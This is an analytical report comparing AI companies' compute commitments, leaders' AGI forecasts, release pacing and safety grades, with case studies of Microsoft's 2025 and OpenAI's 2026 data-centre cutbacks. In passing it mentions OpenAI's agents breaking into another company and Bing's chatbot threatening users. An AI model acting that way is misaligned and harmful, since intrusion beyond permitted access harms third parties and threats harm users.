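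One reply is that an executive can be both sincere and constrained. A chief executive who fears the technology may still think that a company that falls behind will have no influence over how others build it. This is a reasonable defence of Amodei's sincerity, but the compute contracts must have been the constraint for it to support the claim that they make labs act aggressively.

Anthropic's compute commitments probably did not force the timing of its share sale. The company already had almost twice the cash it needed for the next year's compute bills, so it could have waited several months. New shareholders could not have forced the founders to act either. Anthropic told investors that its seven founders would hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. Investors can still pressure the founders by refusing to fund the company, or by selling shares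 and lowering the value of employees' stakes.

Delaying the sale would also have done little for safety by itself, since Anthropic could have kept training models at the same speed with the money it had. The money it raised even makes a slow year easier to afford. Karpf's example shows that Amodei's concern did not stop him from raising money, but it is a poor test of whether he would give up speed. Anthropic did slow down to some extent on 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, when it postponed training its next model.

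## Comparing companies by belief, commitment and conduct

Executives and staff rarely blame compute bills for their hurry, but they may not know the cause or may not want to name it. Comparing companies can show, without relying on these accounts, whether haste follows the size of a company's compute bills, its leader's expectations or the pace of its rivals.

This section compares seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI, which makes the Grok models) and Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models.

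### What leaders expect and what their companies owe

Rented computing is the easiest obligation to compare, because AIStockWire counts every buyer's contracts at face value, including amounts the buyer may never use. OpenAI has signed for $730.4 billion, Anthropic for $671.5 billion, Microsoft for $70.9 billion and Meta for $65.2 billion. All other buyers together have signed for about $32 billion.

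The table divides these sums by annual revenue. For OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, that is revenue in the third quarter of 2026 multiplied by four. OpenAI's revenue that quarter was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. For the other companies, it is 2025 revenue, which makes their ratios slightly too high.

| Company | Leader's forecast | Rented computing, in years of revenue | Who pays for the computing |
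|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company goal of an AI that does research on its own by March 2028 (Sam Altman, October 2025) | 18 | Investors, customers, and suppliers that invest in it |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI in one to two years, perhaps three (Dario Amodei, February 2026) | 10 | Customers, investors, and suppliers that invest in it |
| Google | Even odds of AGI by 2030 (Demis Hassabis, January 2026) | Under 0.1 | Mostly its own profits |
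| Meta | Superintelligence "now in sight" (Mark Zuckerberg, July 2025) | 0.3 | Advertising profits, and more recently a share sale |
| SpaceX's AI division | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026 or 2027 (Elon Musk, January 2026) | Under 0.6 | SpaceX's other businesses, investors, and rent from Anthropic |
| Microsoft | Dismissed claims of AGI (Satya Nadella, February 2025) | 0.25 | Its own profits, partly from renting to OpenAI |
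| Alibaba | AGI is certain, with no date (Eddie Wu, September 2025) | A spending plan worth 0.4, over three years | Its own profits |

OpenAI's ratio falls from 18 to about 15 with a later revenue figure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company was nearly 20% below its own projections for the quarter. The two labs have signed for similar amounts, so the gap between their ratios comes mostly from Anthropic's faster revenue growth.

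Most of what the richer companies owe is for chips, servers, electricity and leases of whole buildings rather than for rented computing. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives the totals for 30 September 2026. Google's parent, Alphabet, had $924.4 billion of material purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of leases that had not started, together about 2.6 times its 2025 revenue. Meta had $454.5 billion of non-cancellable commitments and $355.7 billion of such leases, about four times its revenue. Anthropic's comparable total is about 13 times its revenue.

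The companies calculate these totals differently. Where a price or volume can change, Alphabet counts the most it might have to pay, while Meta counts the least. Microsoft publishes no total for its purchase commitments.

Relative to revenue, the labs and the technology giants are closer in what they owe in the first year. Anthropic must pay about as much in the next 12 months as it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Alphabet must pay $213.4 billion, about half of its 2025 revenue, and Meta must pay $121.4 billion in 2027, about 60% of its 2025 revenue. Neither figure includes rent on the new leases. The gap between the labs and the technology giants has also been narrowing. Leung (2026), in *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, found $821.4 billion of unstarted leases at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026. Sean (2026), in *Leases Not Yet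 Commenced*, says the five companies reported about $1.3 trillion by November.

### Why Amodei doesn't buy for his own forecast

In his February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within ten years at about 90%. He also had a hunch, closer to even odds, that it would take one to two years, or perhaps three. Patel asked why someone who believed that would not buy the biggest data centre he could get.

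Amodei answered that if Anthropic's revenue of about $10 billion a year grew tenfold annually, it would reach $1 trillion in two years. To have enough computing by then, the company would have to order it now. Ordering $1 trillion of computing a year for five years would commit it to paying $5 trillion. If revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company.

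If revenue grew about ninefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach $800 billion rather than $1 trillion. Getting the date wrong would be just as dangerous. He said that a company that had bought compute for a country of geniuses arriving in mid-2027 would go bankrupt if it arrived in mid-2028.

His example is harsher than a real purchase would be, because the bill takes up all the expected revenue. Elsewhere in the interview he describes a lab that spends $100 billion a year on computing and earns $150 billion from the half of it that serves customers. A lab with that margin, expecting $1 trillion, would sign for about $667 billion a year. It could pay if revenue grew a little more than eightfold a year, but not if it grew fivefold. He also assumes that the lab can't cancel or resell any of the capacity, though some contracts allow it.

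Amodei was sure that the revenue would come, and found it hard to imagine that AI would not bring in trillions of dollars before 2030. But he expected most of the money to arrive some time after powerful AI did. An AI might quickly invent cures for many diseases, but companies would still need to manufacture the drugs, test them and get them approved.

Patel objected that Anthropic's purchases looked like those of someone who expected trillions of dollars of value in about ten years. Amodei replied that this was not his view, and that the industry as a whole was buying as much compute as his forecast implied. He estimated that it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and tripling that each year, which would give about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. A company can therefore buy cautiously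 while its leader expects the whole industry to spend on the scale his forecast implies.

### Planning for a bad year

At a New York Times conference in December 2025, Amodei explained how Anthropic decides how much compute to buy. Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* reported that he calls the range of possible revenue a "cone of uncertainty". Anthropic aims to buy an amount it could still pay for if revenue came in at the 10th percentile, meaning there is only a one-in-ten chance of revenue being lower. High profit margins make this easier, because a lab that keeps more of each dollar can survive a bigger shortfall.

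At the time he did not know whether Anthropic's revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026. By the third quarter it was running at $68 billion a year. Anthropic had planned for a poor year, so it ran short of computing and bought $5 billion of short-term capacity.

A lab that follows this rule signs for less computing than its leader's forecast would justify. Its bills should be hard to pay only in the worst tenth of cases, so they should rarely force it to hurry. But each good year raises the 10th percentile of the forecast, and the lab signs for more. In December 2025 Amodei warned that companies could overextend themselves by signing deals that require them to make $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. If computing still takes 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, Anthropic will need about $200 billion a year in revenue from late 2027 until the end of 2030.

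He may still be following his rule. In December 2025, $200 billion was more than 20 times Anthropic's revenue, and it is now three times. If he is following the rule, he must think revenue is about 90% likely to at least triple by then, unless he is counting on ending some contracts early. Outsiders can't check whether he believes this, and the contracts are the best evidence that he does.

Amodei also said at the conference that Anthropic didn't "have to do any code reds", a reference to Altman's order to OpenAI staff a few days earlier. He credited Anthropic's business customers, who bring in steadier revenue and higher margins than consumers do. This is one of the few times a lab's chief executive has linked a company's finances to how calmly it behaves. But he was criticizing a competitor and had a reason to make his own company look prudent.

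### Zuckerberg and the cost of being late

Zuckerberg reached the opposite conclusion from similar uncertainty. In a podcast interview in September 2025, he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the bigger risk. If superintelligence was possible in three years and Meta had built on the assumption that it would take five, he said, the company would be out of position for the most important new technology.

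Amodei worries about buying compute for a date that turns out to be too early, because this could destroy Anthropic. Zuckerberg worries about buying for a date that turns out to be too late, because Meta, which had about $200 billion in revenue in 2025, can survive buying too early. The size of a company's commitments therefore depends on what it can afford to lose as well as on what its leader expects.

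Meta's haste can't come mainly from a fear of bankruptcy, since Zuckerberg chose to risk the money while his company was very profitable. By October 2026, however, Meta was selling $35 billion of stock, according to Second Order's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026), and its capital spending for the year should be $135 billion to $145 billion. If Meta gets more impatient in 2027, its obligations will be a more plausible cause than they were in 2025.

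### Nadella spends heavily without the forecast

On Patel's podcast in February 2025, Nadella called a company's claim to have reached AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said he would be more impressed if the world economy grew at 10% a year. Microsoft was then planning to spend about $80 billion on data centres in a single financial year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts Microsoft's capital spending for 2026 at $170 billion.

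He attributed the spending to customer demand. He warned that a company could go badly wrong by getting caught up in hype about supply, and said that supply and demand had to match at some point. He also expected so much construction that prices would fall, and was glad to be leasing a lot of capacity for 2027 and 2028. A leader can therefore commit large sums to computing capacity without expecting AGI soon, as long as he expects to rent it out.

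However, OpenAI, which had a much bolder forecast, accounted for 45% of Microsoft's unfilled cloud orders early in 2026. Microsoft's data centres were thus partly a bet on Altman's beliefs, even though Microsoft's chief executive didn't share them.

Nadella also had a commercial reason to play down AGI. Under Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI at the time, Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's newest technology if OpenAI's board had declared that the company had built AGI. Other Microsoft leaders disagree with him. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would automate most tasks in white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Anyone labeling Microsoft a low-belief company would have to decide whether to go by Nadella's views or Suleyman's.

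### How the seven companies behave

The next table covers the four kinds of conduct that outsiders can observe. The last column gives the July 2026 grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with winter 2025 grades in brackets. A panel of seven experts grades companies on 37 indicators of responsible conduct.

| Company | Gap between flagship models, around late 2025 | Safety testing | Written safety policy | A choice made for revenue | Grade |
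|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One month (GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2) | Some testers had days where earlier ones had months (2025) | Weakened its pledge to pause | Advertisements in ChatGPT | C (C+) |
| Anthropic | Under four months (Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5) | Safety report at launch | Weakened its pledge to pause | Discounts for multi-year contracts | C+ (C+) |
| Google | Eight months (Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro) | Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety report came weeks after launch | Weakened its pledge to pause | Advertisements in AI search | C (C) |
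| Meta | About a year (Llama 4 to Muse Spark) | Brief safety notes with Llama 4 | Weakened its pledge to pause | Uses conversations with its AI to target advertisements | D+ (D) |
| SpaceX's AI division | Just over four months (Grok 4 to 4.1) | Grok 4's safety report came weeks after launch | Crossing a danger threshold has no set consequence | Rents computing to a rival | F (D) |
| Microsoft | Sells mainly OpenAI's models | Tried GPT-4 in Bing before a safety board approved it (2022) | Published a framework in 2025 | Raised subscription prices when it added an AI assistant | Not graded |
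| Alibaba | Just over four months (Qwen3 to Qwen3-Max) | Discloses more about misaligned behaviour than its peers | No published framework | Free models that draw customers to its cloud | D- (D-) |

The gaps between releases fit the critics' claim, since OpenAI and Anthropic owe the most relative to their revenue and had the shortest gaps. But Anthropic's gap was only about three weeks shorter than those of Alibaba and SpaceX's AI division, and companies choose version numbers partly for marketing. Anthropic's gap also came before its biggest contracts. In April 2026 it signed for more than $100 billion with Amazon, and for Google chips through Broadcom, according to the investor site inter.capital.

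Rivals also tend to launch at about the same time. Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new flagship model, although Google owed outsiders far less for rented computing than Anthropic and OpenAI did. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, SpaceX and Meta launched new models close together in July 2026. OpenAI's came later than it might have because the US government had asked the company to start with a preview for trusted partners so that the model's capabilities could be assessed. These clusters suggest that labs time their launches to match each other's, as one would expect if competition were the main cause.

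The changes to safety policies support the same conclusion. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally, and some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Two of the four owe outsiders at least ten years of revenue for computing, while the other two owe a few months' worth at most. All four also reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

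In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check a new model, after allowing months for earlier ones, and linked this to pressure to keep up with competitors. OpenAI had not yet signed its largest contracts, and it made its $250 billion commitment to Microsoft six months later. It had already announced its Stargate data-centre plan, so its leaders knew that large bills were coming, but contracts it had yet to sign can't have caused the hurry.

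### Safety grades and what they leave out

The two labs with the heaviest compute obligations have the best safety grades, the opposite of what a simple version of the critics' claim predicts. But this doesn't mean that contracts make a lab careful. Both labs began without a profitable parent company, so they had to rent their computing, and with a declared interest in safety, which made them more likely to write safety policies.

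Changes in a company's grade are more useful than the grade itself, because they remove lasting differences between companies. Anthropic's grade stayed the same while the company signed most of its contracts. OpenAI's fell, but its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so the fall may be tiny. Meta's grade rose while the company was raising its spending plans. SpaceX's AI division had the biggest fall, from D to F.

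The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before Anthropic's share sale and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company. Each panel member chose how much weight to give each indicator. Ten of the 37 indicators concern how much information a company shares, so a lab that publishes a lot could get a good grade while launching quickly. The institute also campaigns, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

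Tests of the models avoid some of these problems. A tracker published in December 2026 found large differences in how leading models behave when they act on their own. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst. Alibaba releases many of its models this way. Releasing open weights may therefore affect a company's safety record more than its debts do.

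### Companies that hurry without large debts to outsiders

Google is the clearest case of haste at a company that could easily pay for its computing. In a February 2025 memo, its co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on Gemini that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and recommended a 60-hour week, the New York Times reported. A month later Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and published the model's safety report only after several weeks of criticism. Alphabet's annual revenue was then about $350 billion, and it was paying for its data centres out of profits. Google's behaviour is therefore evidence that a lab can rush without financial pressure from compute commitments. It does little to show whether competition or belief was the cause, because Brin mentioned both competition and a belief that AGI was close.

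Microsoft hurried even earlier, though its leader, Nadella, doubted that AGI was near. In February 2023 it put a chatbot based on an OpenAI model into its search engine, Bing. Nadella said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". Within days the chatbot had insulted and threatened some users, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in Bing in India before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved it. Neither compute bills nor a belief in imminent AGI explains this haste well, but the chance Microsoft saw to take customers from Google does.

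SpaceX's AI division looks like an even stronger case, because a rival, Anthropic, now pays to use its machines under a contract that provides about a third of SpaceX's revenue. That income should relieve most of the pressure from SpaceX's compute bills, yet its AI division has the worst grade of any American company in the index, and the graders found no sign of a meaningful safety team.

The dates weaken this example. SpaceX and Anthropic made their deal in May 2026, weeks before the graders stopped collecting evidence, so the grade mostly describes conduct before the rent began. Before that, the division had large bills of its own. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that xAI was arranging $20 billion for a separate company that would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI. A better test will be whether the division becomes more careful while the rent is coming in. Its launch of Grok 4.5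 in July 2026 came too soon after the deal to show this.

Paying out of profits doesn't remove all financial pressure. In September 2026, Alphabet had $145.3 billion of assets not yet in use, mostly computing equipment and data centres. Once they are ready, it must start recording their declining value as a cost, which lowers its reported profit. Google executives may want new products in time to make up for that. But a fall in profits is much less dangerous than bankruptcy, and the owners of such a company would bear the full cost of a bad launch, unlike the owners of the indebted lab in the earlier example.

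### What seven companies can't show

To separate the effect of leaders' beliefs from the effect of financial commitments, an observer would need to compare four kinds of company. OpenAI and Anthropic have leaders who expect powerful AI soon, and they owe large debts to outsiders. Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI division and Alibaba have leaders with broadly similar expectations, but smaller debts relative to their revenue. Microsoft, judged by Nadella, has neither such expectations nor such large debts. No company in the group is of the fourth kind, with a sceptical leader and many years of revenue committed to outside suppliers. Such a company would be the best test of whether financial commitments alone make a company hurry, but lenders and suppliers would be unlikely to back it.

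Chance is also a serious problem with so few cases. Only six companies remain without Microsoft, which mostly sells another company's models. If bills had no effect on the speed of releases and the order were random, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be the two fastest one time in 15. With four unrelated measures of conduct, the same two companies would rank highest on at least one about a quarter of the time.

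Leaders' public forecasts may not match what they believe. Musk said in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and in January 2026 he gave the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. He may have been too optimistic, or he may have been raising money. Zuckerberg's and Wu's forecasts have no dates, so no one can show that they were wrong. The forecasts also refer to different things, since an AI that can do research on its own and an AI smarter than every human might arrive years apart.

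One company's compute commitments can also affect another company's conduct. Suppose OpenAI launches early because it has to pay Oracle, and Google then launches early to avoid losing customers to OpenAI. OpenAI's commitments would have caused both early launches, but comparing the two companies could suggest that commitments make no difference, even if their effect was large. A limit on OpenAI's contracts might slow down both companies.

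## Commitments that were cut: Microsoft in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026

The seven companies differ in so many ways that comparing them reveals little about what compute bills do. Following one company before and after it cuts its commitments avoids some of that difficulty. Microsoft dropped a large amount of planned data-centre capacity in late 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI lowered its spending plan and gave up several sites in early 2026. If bills make a company hurry, a real cut should make it hurry less. But both companies dropped many things they had never signed for, so we first need to find out how much of each cut was real.

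### Microsoft's retreat

At the start of 2025 Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI data centres in the financial year ending that June. On 21 February, analysts at the brokerage TD Cowen reported that it had cancelled American leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts", about enough to run two large data centres. The analysts learned this from companies in the supply chain, not from Microsoft. They also found that Microsoft had let agreements for more than a gigawatt at larger sites expire (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025, *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says*).

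A month later the analysts raised their estimate and now thought that Microsoft had abandoned 2 gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe within six months (Babu and Lamba, 2025, *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*). In April Microsoft confirmed that it was halting a $1 billion project on three sites in Licking County, Ohio, and would keep two of them as farmland. It had already paused the later phases of a large campus in Wisconsin (O'Brien, 2025, *Microsoft is shelving plans for a $1 billion Ohio AI data center*).

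Microsoft answered by repeating that its $80 billion plan was on track, though it might "strategically pace or adjust" its building in some areas. The analysts and the company could both be right, because leases signed in 2025 were often for buildings that would open two or three years later, so dropping them barely changed spending in 2025. In *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Ontiveros and Barkin (2025) estimated that the slowdown in leasing would matter only from 2027. They thought it more important that Microsoft had frozen 1.5 gigawatts of its own construction that was due to open in 2025 and 2026.

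### Signed leases and agreements left to lapse

A data-centre developer usually looks for a tenant before it builds, because lenders want to know who will pay the rent. The tenant first signs a preliminary document, such as a letter of intent or a statement of qualifications, which gives it a claim on the site before it owes anything. The formal lease then commits the tenant to years of rent once the building is ready. A tenant can abandon a preliminary agreement by letting its deadline pass, but it can get out of a lease only with the landlord's consent or for a reason the lease allows.

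Microsoft had never signed leases for most of the capacity it gave up. Patel and colleagues wrote that the 2 gigawatts consisted only of non-binding letters, and that Microsoft had walked away from far more of them. It kept about 5 gigawatts under binding leases that would start between 2025 and 2028. At Nvidia's estimate of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, building and equipping the 2 gigawatts would have cost $100 billion to $120 billion. Counting the letters as commitments would show a drop of that size, although Microsoft had never owed the money.

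The few hundred megawatts in TD Cowen's February note were different because Microsoft had signed those leases and then cancelled them. Microsoft cited delays in power and construction, a tactic Meta had also used when it cut back after its spending on the metaverse, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Microsoft Scraps Multiple Data Center Leases* (2025). A landlord's delay can therefore let a tenant out of a lease that the tenant no longer wants for other reasons. Anthropic has a similar chance to leave its contract with Lambda.

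These leases were a small part of the total. They came to 200 megawatts, equal to 4% of the 5 gigawatts of future leases that Microsoft kept. Data Center Frontier's *Does It Matter If Microsoft Is Cancelling AI Data Center Leases?* compares the 200 megawatts with the estimated 20 gigawatts that Microsoft leased in total, and finds that more than 98% remained unchanged.

The lapsed letters still affected other companies. SemiAnalysis estimates that Microsoft signed more than 60% of all new large leases in the United States and elsewhere between early 2023 and mid-2024, and its letters had tied up many more sites that rivals wanted. Those sites became available when Microsoft let the letters lapse. TD Cowen found that Google took over capacity abroad and Meta did so in the United States.

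### Where OpenAI's demand went

TD Cowen's analysts first guessed that Microsoft had ordered too much capacity, but stressed that this was only their interpretation. In their March note, they said Microsoft had more capacity than its new forecast required, mainly because it had decided not to support additional training of OpenAI's models. Their earlier inquiries had indicated that the paused campus in Wisconsin was meant for OpenAI.

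The two companies had loosened their partnership in January 2025. Until then OpenAI could buy computing only from Microsoft. Under the new terms it could build its own capacity for research and training, though Microsoft kept the right to make the first offer. On the same day OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres.

Microsoft lost this business partly because of slow construction, according to Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025) in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*. Oracle broke ground on its site in Abilene, Texas, in May 2024 and was running it by September 2025, while the first phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin campus was still not working more than two years after construction began. But Microsoft also had reasons not to take all of OpenAI's contracts. With all of them, OpenAI would have made up close to half of the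 revenue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, within a few years. The work would also have earned a return of about 20%, against 35% to 40% for Microsoft as a whole.

OpenAI's demand for computing did not shrink when Microsoft cut its commitments. TD Cowen called the effect on the market for leased data centres "net neutral". OpenAI signed with Oracle, and later with CoreWeave, Amazon, Google and others. AIStockWire puts the Oracle contracts at about $300 billion, and Ontiveros and his co-authors put them above $420 billion.

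Microsoft's retreat therefore moved obligations from a very profitable company to one that loses money. Before 2025 Microsoft carried most of the risk of building for OpenAI, but afterwards OpenAI signed for much of the capacity itself. If financial obligations make labs hurry, OpenAI should have hurried more in the second half of 2025 than before. Its releases did come closer together, with GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. But Google released a strong rival model between the last two, and Altman's "code red" was a response to competition.

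### What Microsoft spent and leased afterwards

The pullback did not last. By November 2025, according to Ontiveros and colleagues, Microsoft was buying any capacity it could get quickly, including machines it rented from smaller cloud companies and rented out again at a thin margin. It had underestimated how much computing other customers would want. Some of the companies that had taken its old sites were now better placed to supply those customers.

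Microsoft spent more than $145 billion on buildings and equipment in the financial year that ended in June 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. That is about 80% above the $80 billion plan it had defended a year earlier. Rivkin's *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT:NASDAQ)* reports that the company's leases that had not yet started rose from $196.6 billion to $329.1 billion. These leases, mostly for data centres, begin between the financial years 2027 and 2033. Even so, Foley (2026), in *Microsoft*, expected customers to face capacity shortages for the foreseeable future.

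Microsoft's forecast for 2026 capital spending also fell that July, from $190 billion to $175 billion, but the company had not cut its commitments or changed what it planned to build. It had decided to spread the cost of its buildings over 25 years instead of 15. Under accounting rules, that change means many future leases will not count as capital spending, according to CFO Dive.

Microsoft's commitments fell when it expected less demand and rose when it expected more. Ontiveros and his co-authors blame the pause partly on "a lack of belief in AI", which fits Nadella's public doubts about AGI. This supports the first half of the common-cause explanation, that leaders' expectations determine how much compute a company commits to. The second half, that the same expectations determine how fast it launches models, is hard to examine at Microsoft because it mainly sells another company's models.

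The episode is also weak evidence about the effect of bills, because a cut can make a company more patient only if the bill was making it impatient. The leases Microsoft cancelled were tiny next to its profits, and it had faced no risk of bankruptcy before the cut. In the invented example, a lab would wait whether it owed 20 or had cut its bill to 10.

### OpenAI's plan falls and rises again

OpenAI is a better candidate, because it depends on investors to pay its bills. In February 2026 it told them that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030 (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). It had earlier spoken of more than $1.4 trillion for AI infrastructure "in the coming years". The figures may differ partly because the earlier one covered infrastructure and had no end date, so it could include buildings, power plants and spending after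 2030.

The reports of the new target did not mention any contract that OpenAI had cancelled. Its 2025 agreements with Oracle and Microsoft come to about $550 billion, nearly as much as the new target, although some of those payments may fall after 2030. *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, a Chinese report by 鲍 and 张 from September 2026, still lists the $250 billion agreement with Microsoft, along with an Amazon agreement that OpenAI had expanded to $138 billion over eight years. It also reports that Oracle's unfilled orders had reached $638 billion. That figure is for the end of Oracle's financial year in May, three months after the supposed cut, and was more than four times the total a year before. If OpenAI had got out of a large part of its Oracle contract, Oracle's unfilled orders should have reflected it.

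OpenAI's contracts may be more flexible than they look. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its finance chief, Friar (2026), wrote in January that the company commits money in stages, "against real demand signals", and builds flexibility into its contracts. If so, it could shed some obligations without a public cancellation. But she had reason to reassure investors, and outsiders cannot check her account. OpenAI has not published its contracts as Anthropic has, and most of the contract value AIStockWire counted has no disclosed cancellation terms.

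Five months after the cut, OpenAI reversed it. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that the company now expected to spend about $750 billion by 2030, and the presentation OpenAI prepared that month gave about $856 billion for computing and infrastructure. OpenAI also raised its forecast of 2030 revenue from more than $280 billion in February to $350 billion in July, according to Stan. That is an increase of about a quarter, the same as the increase in planned spending from $600 billion to $750 billion, so in both months OpenAI planned to spend about 2.1 times its 2030 revenue on compute. The matching increases suggest that OpenAI bases its spending plan on expected sales. The company could also be adjusting its sales forecast until the spending looks affordable, and investors could not easily tell which.

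### Abilene, the UK and Norway

Between March and April 2026 OpenAI also dropped plans for three sites, all belonging to its Stargate programme.

At Abilene, the developer Crusoe was putting up eight buildings for Oracle and OpenAI, with a total capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. Oracle and OpenAI had also discussed adding around 600 megawatts next door, but they dropped the plan in early March after negotiations dragged on over financing and "OpenAI's changing needs", according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* adds a technical reason. Power for the new buildings would have taken another year, and by then Nvidia would be selling a much better generation of chips, so OpenAI would have been paying for outdated machines.

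The two companies had never finalised the lease for the expansion. The original campus went ahead, as did the wider agreement under which Oracle supplies OpenAI with 4.5 gigawatts across several states. OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure said the company had chosen to put the extra capacity in other locations. Three weeks later Microsoft agreed to take two new buildings and a power plant beside the campus, on the site that OpenAI and Oracle had let go (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want*). In 2025 competitors such as Oracle had taken sites that Microsoft let go.

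In Britain OpenAI had promised even less. Its partner Nscale, a data-centre builder, announced in September 2025 that OpenAI would "explore" renting up to 8,000 Nvidia chips early in 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. OpenAI labelled its commitments to the British government non-binding. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* found no building work or planning application at the only site Nscale had named. OpenAI paused the project on 9 April, citing energy costs and regulation, but the British AI minister told the Financial Times that only "the financing environment for OpenAI" had changed.

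A week later, Microsoft took over capacity in Norway that OpenAI had planned to rent. In 2025 OpenAI had described itself as the "initial offtaker with the option to scale" at Nscale's campus in Narvik, but Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that it never concluded an agreement with Nscale. Microsoft's rental of the chips adds to the $6.2 billion it had already committed to the site. OpenAI told ITPro that it would still get capacity there through Microsoft (*Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*). OpenAI already has to spend $250 billion with Microsoft, so renting in Norway this way may help it meet that commitment instead of adding a new one.

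The table sets out how firm each commitment was before the company cut it.

| What the company cut | What it had before | What happened | Who took the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: leases for a few hundred megawatts | Signed leases | Microsoft cancelled them, citing landlords' delays | Not reported |
| Microsoft: 2 gigawatts or more in the US and Europe | Preliminary agreements | Microsoft let them lapse | Google, Meta, Oracle and others |
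| Microsoft: its own sites in Ohio and Wisconsin | Land and building plans | Microsoft paused work | Nobody; two Ohio sites stay farmland |
| OpenAI: $1.4 trillion plan | An announced total | OpenAI lowered it in February 2026 and raised it in July | Does not apply |
| OpenAI: Abilene expansion | A lease under negotiation | Talks ended | Microsoft |
| OpenAI: UK site | A plan to "explore" renting chips | OpenAI paused it | Google, according to Bloomberg |
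| OpenAI: Norwegian site | Talks and an option | OpenAI signed nothing with Nscale | Microsoft, which will supply OpenAI |

The cancelled leases in the first row are the only clear case of a company getting out of a signed obligation, and that company, Microsoft, had the least need to.

OpenAI also gave up much less capacity than it added. Its share of the Norwegian site would have been about half of 230 megawatts, so together with Abilene it dropped roughly 700 megawatts, plus some chips in Britain. In July it announced a site in Georgia that is to reach 3.2 gigawatts by 2032, more than four times as much (*OpenAI算力開支目標飆升至7500億美元*, in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報).

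The bigger change may be in how OpenAI pays for data centres. It had intended to own them with its Stargate partners, but in practice it has abandoned that idea and prefers to lease, according to the Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. Leasing spares OpenAI from raising money for construction but commits it to years of rent, which is harder to cut than a construction budget. The move can therefore shrink the plan that investors see while enlarging the part that OpenAI cannot escape. Landlords also have to trust OpenAI to pay, and one person involved in the projects told the Financial Times that they preferred Microsoft as a tenant because it was more creditworthy.

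### Missed targets

OpenAI lowered its compute spending plan after a good year for revenue. It took in $13 billion in revenue in 2025, against a projection of $10 billion, and spent $8 billion instead of the $9 billion it had expected, according to *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Manila Times. But ChatGPT missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It had about 900 million in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

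On 27 April the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets early in 2026, after losing ground to Anthropic among programmers and business customers. Friar had told other leaders she feared OpenAI could not afford future computing contracts unless sales grew faster. climateerinvest's *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the opening of the Journal's report, adds that directors had questioned Altman's efforts to secure even more computing power.

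Altman and Friar called the report "ridiculous" and said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can", according to The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the two people who knew the conversation best denied the claim. They also had a strong reason to deny it, because OpenAI was preparing to go public and its suppliers were borrowing money based on its commitments.

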